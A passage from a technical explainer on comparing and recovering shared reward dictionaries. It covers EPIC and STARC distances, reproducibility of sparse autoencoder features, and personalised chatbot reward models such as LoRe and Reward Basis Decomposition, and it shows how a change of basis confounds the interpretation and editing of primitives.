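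EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

Positive scaling does not change the correlation. The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that if rewards depend only on the next state, the standardisation just subtracts a constant. EPIC then reduces to the correlation between the raw rewards. The same holds for our example, where rewards depend only on the current place.

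Gleave and colleagues show that EPIC can distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour. In one small grid world, two reward functions lead to the same best route, but only one includes a cliff with a heavy penalty. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the floor becomes slippery, the best routes differ, because the agent penalised for the cliff takes a detour.

The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one depends on which transitions the analyst includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze that matches the true one except for a larger reward at a "mirage" far from the goal. The distance was 0.017 on transitions from random movement and 0.00005 on those from an expert, because neither often went near the mirage. On a mixture of both, it was 0.40. Agents trained on this reward had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents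 trained on the true reward. Including every conceivable transition can also make the distance unreliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values may be inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also take into account where actions actually lead. The steps are:

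1. Choose a fixed policy π and replace the reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the places S′ to which the action may lead, where V is the value of following π.
2. Divide the result by its size.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for instance the ordinary Euclidean distance.

Computing a STARC distance starts with the linear map L that we used earlier to remove shaping. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order, whereas the EPIC distance can be positive even then. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, the most reward that can be lost by optimising the wrong function. Across 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

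Rewards that are equivalent under one STARC distance are equivalent under all of them, but the distance between other rewards depends on which one is used. For example, the Euclidean distance between the home and water primitives is 1.41 if π always walks to the meadow and 1.78 if π moves at random. Estimating distances from samples can add further error. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with 1.26 for a similar reward, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite.

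To compare dictionaries, we can replace the cosines with these distances and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the smallest sum. With four places, suppose the true primitives are home, (4, 0, 0, 0), and water, (0, 1, 1, 0), and the learner returns (4, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1, 0). Pairing home with (4, 0, 0, 0) and water with (4, 1, 1, 0) gives EPIC distances of 0 and 0.82. The other pairing gives 0.14 and 0.89, so the algorithm selects the first.

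Under both distances, a reward and its negative are opposites. If the weights can be negative, a fair comparison should measure the distances to a learned primitive and to its negative, and use the smaller one. In a small world, ignoring sign this way can make two different primitives look the same. Without the meadow, for example, home and water become exact opposites once we subtract their averages.

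Because L is linear, we can also apply it to every column of both dictionaries before calculating the cosines or the principal angles. Since L(DM) equals (LD)M, the principal angles are then unaffected by either shaping or a change of basis.

### Chance levels and unequal sizes

Matching picks the most favourable pairs, so even random primitives have a mean matched cosine well above zero. In the running example, a learner that knew the correct plane and chose two random directions in it would score 0.81 on average. The mixed dictionaries, with scores of 0.67 and 0.78, fall below this random baseline.

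The absolute cosine expected by chance falls as the number of dimensions rises. Before any matching, two random directions average 0.64 in a plane, 0.34 in six dimensions and 0.16 in 25. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports the matched cosine of two random dictionaries of the same size as a baseline. A stricter baseline for primitive rewards would be to multiply the learned dictionary by many random matrices M and match each result with the true dictionary. The multiplication keeps the column space, so only a learner that has found the primitives themselves should score clearly above this baseline.

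Eldagla and colleagues compare total rewards instead of primitives. They count the artificial users whose recovered total reward is closer to their own true total reward than to any other user's. With N users, the chance rate is 1/N.

When the dictionaries differ in size, Song and colleagues match as many pairs as the smaller one allows and average over those, so surplus primitives don't lower the score. A learner that returns (4, 0, 0), (4, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) scores a perfect 1, although one of its primitives is spurious and makes the weights ambiguous. Reporting both the share of true primitives that the learner found and the share of learned primitives that match a true one would reveal the problem.

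### Agreement between runs

With real demonstrators, there is no true dictionary to compare with. A common substitute is to train the same model several times from different random starting points and match the resulting dictionaries. If the data and method determine the primitives, the dictionaries should agree.

A learned dictionary can fit the data well without matching the true one, so this test is still needed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. One common type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a learned partner with a cosine above 0.8. Another type, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of non-zero weights, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the remaining three types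 found 7 to 9%. Interpretability scores were also unreliable. On a real language model, autoencoders whose directions stayed close to random starting values scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, each with about 32,000 features. They matched features between the two autoencoders twice, once by the directions that detect features and once by the directions that the features add. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% were shared. For a larger autoencoder on the language model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Song and colleagues report a more encouraging mean matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, but they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The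 rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51, and the most common ones had 0.96.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The unstable features, meaning those that didn't recur, still spanned largely the same space in each run. The main directions of one run's unstable features described those of another run well.

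A simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues showed that a change of basis can produce this pattern. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions could describe the same plane. The simulation doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

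If two runs return different primitives, at least one of them is wrong, but two runs that agree may share the same mistake. In the running example, a method that minimises the dictionary's volume returns (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1) every time, but their mean matched cosine with the true primitives is 0.78. Runs may also agree only because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains an earlier success in matching features across the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, since the autoencoders used there all started from the same seed.

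Agreement between runs can also understate how well a dictionary recovers the true features. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 features to describe 80 true ones, the learned features had a mean matched cosine of 0.95 with the true ones, but only 0.77 between runs. Several learned features closely matched the same true one, and different runs had different selections. With only 80 features for 800 true ones, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

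Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward functions learned with different techniques or data by their EPIC distances. A large group is more likely to be correct, since several methods have arrived at a similar answer. Agreement between methods is stronger evidence than agreement between runs of one method, because different methods are less likely to share a bias.

Li tests agreement between runs by removing a feature from an image-processing network, separately removing its match from another run, and comparing how each removal changes the network's output. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the number of features. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches.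 To check the test, Li compared each autoencoder with a reordered and rescaled copy, for which every pair must pass. A similar test for reward dictionaries could remove a primitive from each demonstrator's total reward and compare how the predicted behaviour changes.

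## What have experiments with shared reward dictionaries recovered?

Researchers have fitted shared reward dictionaries to simulated agents in grid worlds and to people's choices between chatbot answers. Such experiments can test whether the learned rewards predict behaviour, whether they match each demonstrator's total reward, or whether the dictionary contains the true primitives, but most test only prediction. None of the experiments below compares individual learned primitives with the true ones, although in most of them the experimenters knew the true primitives.

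### Five primitives in a grid world

In their 2014 study, Mangin and Oudeyer moved from agents that roll downhill to agents that plan. The world is a 10 by 10 grid with four possible moves. A move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The reward may depend on both the cell and the move, so a reward function has 400 numbers. They drew five primitives at random and mixed them to create up to 100 tasks. In the standard setting, the learner saw ten demonstrations of each task, each ten steps long.

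Fitting 100 tasks separately means estimating 40,000 numbers from only 100 observed moves per task. The dictionary model has 2,500 numbers, with 2,000 for the primitives and 500 for the weights.

The learner assumes that the expert follows a softmax policy. It adjusts the rewards to reduce the squared difference between the predicted probability and observed frequency of each move, counting errors more heavily in cells the expert visited often. As in the 2012 work, it alternates between improving the dictionary and the weights.

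Mangin and Oudeyer scored the dictionary learner on each task by computing the best policy for its learned total reward and measuring how much true reward that policy earned on average over all starting cells. They compared it with a "flat" learner that fitted each task separately. With many tasks and a moderate number of demonstrations per task, the dictionary learner earned more than the flat one, and its results improved as the number of tasks grew. They report these results only as curves.

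The dictionary learner also did better than the flat learner in a harder test, in which the expert demonstrated each of about 100 new mixtures of the same five primitives only once. From the ten or so moves in each demonstration, the dictionary learner had to infer only five weights, while the flat learner had to infer 400 numbers. In maps of the learned values, the flat learner often valued only the area around the demonstration, whereas the dictionary learner could estimate values in parts of the grid where the expert had never gone, which may explain why it did better.

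Mangin and Oudeyer also tried two simpler ways to build a dictionary from the flat learner's results. One used the rewards learned for 15 of the training tasks as features. The other used the first five principal components of all the separately learned rewards. Both did worse on new tasks than the dictionary learned jointly with the weights.

Their explanation is that principal component analysis treats two rewards as similar if their 400 numbers are close, which is a poor guide to behaviour. In our world with four places, changing the total reward from (4, 2, 2, 0) to (8, 4, 4, 0) moves it by 4.9 but makes no difference to an optimal agent. Changing it to (4, 4.5, 2, 0) moves it by only 2.5, yet the agent settles at the well instead of at home. Shaping causes the same problem, because even perfect knowledge of a softmax expert's policy would determine only 300 of the 400 numbers in the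 grid world, and each separate fit can fill in the other 100 differently. The principal components may then partly describe these arbitrary differences. Joint learning avoids this because it measures errors in behaviour.

The results are good evidence that the learner recovered total rewards well enough to act on them. They don't show whether any of the five learned columns resembled a true primitive, because a change of basis doesn't affect the score.

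### Users in place of demonstrations

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. It usually learns a single reward for everyone, even when people disagree. In 2025, three groups proposed instead representing each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared primitive rewards. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) say that Shenfeld and colleagues and Bose and colleagues use the same architecture as they do.

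In this model, user u's total reward for an answer y is

r_u(y) = w_u1·φ₁(y) + … + w_uK·φ_K(y)

and the probability that the user prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r_u(y₁) − r_u(y₂)), where σ is the function from the model of unreliable experts. In the simplest version, a pretrained network first turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Each primitive is then a column of 4,096 coefficients, and A has one column of weights per user.

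Users don't plan ahead when they compare two answers, so potential shaping doesn't arise. Their choices don't determine any part of the reward that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The change-of-basis ambiguity also remains, since the choices depend only on the total rewards.

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated users. They computed 13 features of each answer, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each user either liked or disliked each feature. The model learned its own features from the choices of 60 such users, then fitted only the weights for 500 new ones. With 32 learned features, it predicted 71% of the new users' choices after 10 examples from each user, 77% after 30 and 79% after 90. When the network learned its features from data that did not identify which user had made each choice,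 fitting new weights on those features did not help.

Barreto and colleagues write that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use. The experiment doesn't test this, although the 13 true criteria were available. With 32 learned features, a one-to-one matching would leave at least 19 unmatched. The simulated users' likes and dislikes were independent of one another, and independent component analysis uses this kind of independence to find true primitives. But the training only minimised prediction error, so it didn't favour the true features over mixtures of them.

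### Unstable training

Shenfeld and colleagues found that oversized weights and primitives hurt performance, and they traced the problem to the non-unique factorisation. They penalised the weights and also changed the starting point. They arranged the observed choices in a matrix with one row per user and one column per pair of answers, and started from its singular value decomposition.

To test these measures, they trained ten models on the same data from different random seeds, with and without each measure. Without the singular value decomposition, performance varied much more from seed to seed, especially for new users. It also varied more without the penalty.

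For the users in the training data, a change of basis can't explain these differences, so some runs may have ended at poor local solutions. For new users, the differences may also come from the penalty that Shenfeld and colleagues put on the squared weights when they fit a new user, because this penalty depends on the basis.

Suppose a new user of our dictionary has compared only home with the meadow, and we know home is worth 4 more. A very small penalty then selects the smallest weights that give this difference.

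| Primitives | Weights selected | Predicted total reward |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1) | (½, ½) | (4, ½, ½) |
| (4, 2, 2) and (8, 1, 1) | (0.2, 0.4) | (4, 0.8, 0.8) |

The three dictionaries are equivalent, yet they give different predictions about water. Once the user has also compared water with the meadow, the predictions agree. So a change of basis leaves the predictions unchanged only if the data determine the new user's total reward or if the penalty applies to the total reward instead of the weights.

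Shenfeld and colleagues looked at the primitives themselves. They had a language model play 84 artificial users, each with two traits from a list of seven attributes, such as a preference for long or short answers. After training, GPT-4 read the answers that scored highest and lowest on each learned dimension and named the dimension. Some names, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely resembled the attributes assigned to the users.

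This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report a score for the match, and the design was unusually favourable. The 84 users cover every pair of attributes in every combination of directions. If all of them count equally, their weights on different attributes are uncorrelated, which is one of the conditions for the singular axes to coincide with the true primitives. Real people's preferences for length and formality may well be correlated.

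They also tested the model on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two answers 15 times, and the system inferred their weights from these choices. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This doesn't show that each person needed their own weights, because a single shared adjustment could also have won if most volunteers wanted, say, shorter answers. Giving some volunteers answers personalised for someone else would have tested whether individual weights mattered.

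### Does personalisation improve predictions?

In LoRe, Bose and colleagues constrain each user's weights on the shared functions to be non-negative and sum to one. They call these functions "primitive reward functions" and evaluate them by how accurately they predict users' choices. One of their datasets, PersonalLLM, contains answers scored by ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a random mixture of these ten scores, so the ten models are the true primitives.

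In the most diverse setting, nearly every user follows only one of the ten models, so the demonstrations are almost pure. Such demonstrations can determine the primitives if the learner also selects the smallest dictionary that fits them. LoRe doesn't require the smallest dictionary, and Bose and colleagues don't compare the functions it learns with the ten models.

On PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated by 1,500 people from 75 countries, LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a single shared reward. Later work casts doubt on this advantage. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) ran LoRe on the same three sources of data in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows how many percentage points LoRe gained over a single shared reward in each paper.

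| Data | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | +7.4 | −1.4 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse users | +6.6 | −1.9 |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | +2.8 | −2.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 examples per user | +5.6 | +1.8 |
| Reddit summaries, 150 examples per user | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| PRISM | +8.5 | −0.1 |

Lee and colleagues retrained their entire underlying network, while Bose and colleagues used a different one and kept it fixed, so the second column is not an exact replication. Its results still make it hard to attribute the large gains to the model.

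Eldagla and colleagues found that the code released with LoRe stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the network with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick out the preferred answer from the punctuation alone, and every learned primitive converged on the one direction that detected this formatting. When the researchers formatted both answers the same way, accuracy on new choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings.

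They also found that the code used a column from an internal layer of the pretrained network as the network's reward direction. LoRe's penalty is supposed to keep the primitives close to the real reward direction. They corrected this error as well.

Citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, Eldagla and colleagues attribute the difference in reported accuracy to the formatting fault. It isn't obvious how the fault led to the published figures, because a single shared reward could use the same punctuation, and LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%. In any case, a dictionary can predict well when all its columns have learned to detect brackets, so good predictions can reveal very little about the primitives.

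Lee and colleagues also propose their own method. It describes each user by a probability distribution and compares that distribution with K learned reference distributions, one for each primitive. It gives more weight to primitives whose reference distributions are closer to the user's. An extra term in the loss pushes the reference distributions apart. For the most diverse PersonalLLM users, the method predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for a shared reward. On PRISM, it predicted 61.8%, compared with 60.1%. Without the extra term, the method's accuracy fell to 91.7% for the PersonalLLM users and 58.2% on PRISM.

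Their loss breaks the tie between equivalent dictionaries because it makes the model less confident when a user's primitives favor different answers. We can treat our first demonstrator, with total reward (4, 2, 2), as a user choosing between home and the meadow. With the true primitives scaled to (12, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3), the weights are (⅓, ⅔) and the model gives home a probability of 75%. If we use the two total rewards as primitives, the weights are (1, 0) and the probability is 98%. A user with this total reward would choose home 98% of the time, so the loss is lower for the wrong dictionary. The loss thus tends to assign each user to one primitive, which should help when users are nearly pure, as the most diverse PersonalLLM users are, but mislead when users mix primitives more evenly.

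Lee and colleagues report accuracy and the names a language model gave to the primitives, but they do not compare the primitives with the ten PersonalLLM models. They tried 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 primitives, and accuracy on PersonalLLM was highest with 8.

### Planted preferences

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition with the ambiguity in mind. It splits each user's weights into a part that all users share and an individual part:

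w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The total reward is then D·w̄ + D·δ_u. We can set every δ_u to zero to measure how much accuracy the individual parts contribute. The weights may be negative, so one user can reward what another penalises.

Eldagla and colleagues state that measurements on single columns of the dictionary are meaningless. For example, a change of basis can give any value to the cosine between a column and a direction that represents confidence, without altering a prediction. In our example, the second primitive can be (4t, 1, 1) for any t, and its cosine with the home direction is 0 at t = 0, 0.94 at t = 1 and −0.94 at t = −1. The one limit is that no column can align perfectly with a direction that lies partly outside the column space. Because the cosine is otherwise arbitrary, they report only the shared direction D·w̄ and the users' total directions D·w_u.

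The first test of the method used 60 artificial users with known preferences. Each user liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others. All users judged the same pool of 1,200 answers, and for 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users made opposite choices. In one run, a single reward for everyone predicted 52% of choices, compared with 91% for each user's own learned reward.

With one primitive, Reward Basis Decomposition had an accuracy of 0.8897, compared with 0.5088 for LoRe. The difference comes from the constraint on the weights. LoRe requires each user's weights to sum to one, so with one primitive every user has the same reward. Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights, so two users can disagree. With two primitives, LoRe reached 0.8881, since it can learn a direction and its opposite.

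These figures also suggest that accuracy can be misleading as a way to count primitives. A model with one primitive can only rank answers along a single line, in one direction or the other, yet it predicted 89% of the choices of users whose preferences involved ten concepts. Accuracy stopped improving at about four primitives.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested the total rewards directly, by counting the users whose learned direction was closer to their own true direction than to any other user's. Reward Basis Decomposition did better than LoRe in 10 of 12 paired runs, by 16 percentage points on average. It matched only about half of the users correctly, though this was well above chance. A model can therefore predict users' choices well but still match many of them to the wrong true reward.

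In another test, Eldagla and colleagues took the embeddings of real answers from PRISM, removed the existing preference along one direction, and then added an artificial one, so that half the simulated users liked that direction and half disliked it. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the added preference to 83% with a moderate one, and the method assigned 99% of users to the right group.

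With the preference eight times as strong, accuracy stayed at 83% and all users were in the right group, but the measure of how well the learned space aligned with the planted direction fell from 0.67 to 0.10. The paper doesn't discuss this drop. Whatever the cause, good predictions and correct groups did not guarantee that the model had found the planted direction.

### Preferences of real users

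On real data, the individual parts of the weights didn't help. Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries. For the main test, they selected 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 choices each. Reward Basis Decomposition was 3 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, while LoRe was 3 points less accurate. LoRe's accuracy was 99.5% on its training data but only 61% on new choices.

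The whole gain came from the shared direction. Setting the individual parts to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Removing the penalty on the individual parts made no difference, so the penalty doesn't explain why they failed to help. A simple lack of data doesn't explain it either, because they gave no gain even among the 37 users with at least 250 choices each.

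The same held for new users. The shared direction predicted 66.6% of their choices. Fitting individual weights to five choices from each user gave 65.4% accuracy, and fitting them to 50 gave 66.1%. On PRISM, a user's own direction predicted their choices no better than the direction of another user chosen at random.

Eldagla and colleagues don't conclude that people have no individual preferences. Their method could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the embeddings don't represent linearly. They also used embeddings from only one network, and PRISM has few choices per user. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 1.7 points on PRISM, which suggests that the data may contain individual preferences, although they didn't isolate the contribution of the individual weights in the same way. For now, the evidence that a linear dictionary captures real differences between people is weak,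 and such a dictionary isn't worth interpreting if the differences don't improve predictions.

Even the shared direction, which a change of basis doesn't affect, was hard to determine. The average cosine between shared directions from different seeds was 0.82 after 1,500 training steps and 0.9999 after 10,000, so the early disagreement was due to slow convergence. But when Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted each half separately, the cosine between the two shared directions was only 0.37.

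The two directions nevertheless behaved very similarly. Their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with an accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of that half's own direction. This is probably because real answers vary very little along many of the 4,096 dimensions, so the coefficients there barely affect any score, like the reward of a place the agent never visits. Comparing total rewards by the scores they give to realistic answers is therefore safer than comparing them by the angle between their coefficients.

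### Which uses survive the ambiguity?

In the table, we apply two equivalent dictionaries from our running example to some common uses. Unless otherwise noted, the agent is the first demonstrator, whose total reward is (4, 2, 2).

| Use | Primitives (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | Primitives (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how much more the agent values home than the well | 2 | 2 |
| Fit a new agent with total reward (4, 1, 1) | Exact, with weights (1, 1) | Exact, with weights (0, 1) |
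| Compare the two demonstrators' total rewards | Cosine 0.90 | Cosine 0.90 |
| Name the second primitive by its highest-scoring places | Well and stream | Home |
| Rank the agent's values by weight | 1 for the first, 2 for the second | −1 for the first, 2 for the second |
| Delete the first primitive | Leaves (0, 2, 2) | Leaves (8, 2, 2) |

Prediction is still possible even when the primitive reward functions cannot be uniquely recovered, because it uses only the total reward. This includes predicting what a known agent will do in a new environment, as long as the data determine that agent's total reward well enough.

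**Fitting a new mixture** still works if the new agent's total reward lies in the column space, which for both dictionaries is the set of rewards of the form (x, y, y). For an agent that likes only the well, with total reward (0, 1, 0), the closest either dictionary can get is (0, ½, ½). When there is little data from the new agent, the penalty should be on the total reward, as in Reward Basis Decomposition, so that the prediction doesn't depend on the basis.

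**A primitive's name** depends on which dictionary is recovered. Someone who named the second primitive after its highest-scoring places would call it "water" in one dictionary and "home" in the other. The names that language models give to learned primitives have the same weakness, however sensible they sound. Justifying a name requires an assumption that rules out mixing, such as sparse weights or pure demonstrations, and evidence that the data satisfy it.

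Naming a recovered reward also requires a reliable reference. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs of answers that differed in a single concept, then used each model's pairs to find a direction for that concept. Across six concepts, the two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.67. For repetition, it was −0.25, so the same direction could score as repetitive against one model's examples and as the opposite against the other's.

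**Ranking a person's values by weight** requires both the true primitives and a common scale for them, such as their ranges. In the second dictionary, the agent wrongly seems to dislike home. Even with the true primitives, the ranking would depend on their arbitrary units if we had no common scale. We can avoid the problem by asking how much the person prefers one specific option to another, which depends only on the total reward.

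**Editing one primitive** can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose we want the agent to stop caring about home, so we delete the home primitive. This works with the first dictionary, but with the second, the agent's reward for being at home doubles from 4 to 8, because the deleted primitive had a negative weight that offset part of the other one. Similarly, a developer who deletes a primitive labelled "flattery" from a user's reward could make a chatbot more flattering. Rescaling and reordering don't cause this problem, so the edit is safe if the learner has ruled out mixing. Otherwise, we should edit the total reward directly. Setting its value at home to zero gives (0, 2, 2) with either dictionary.
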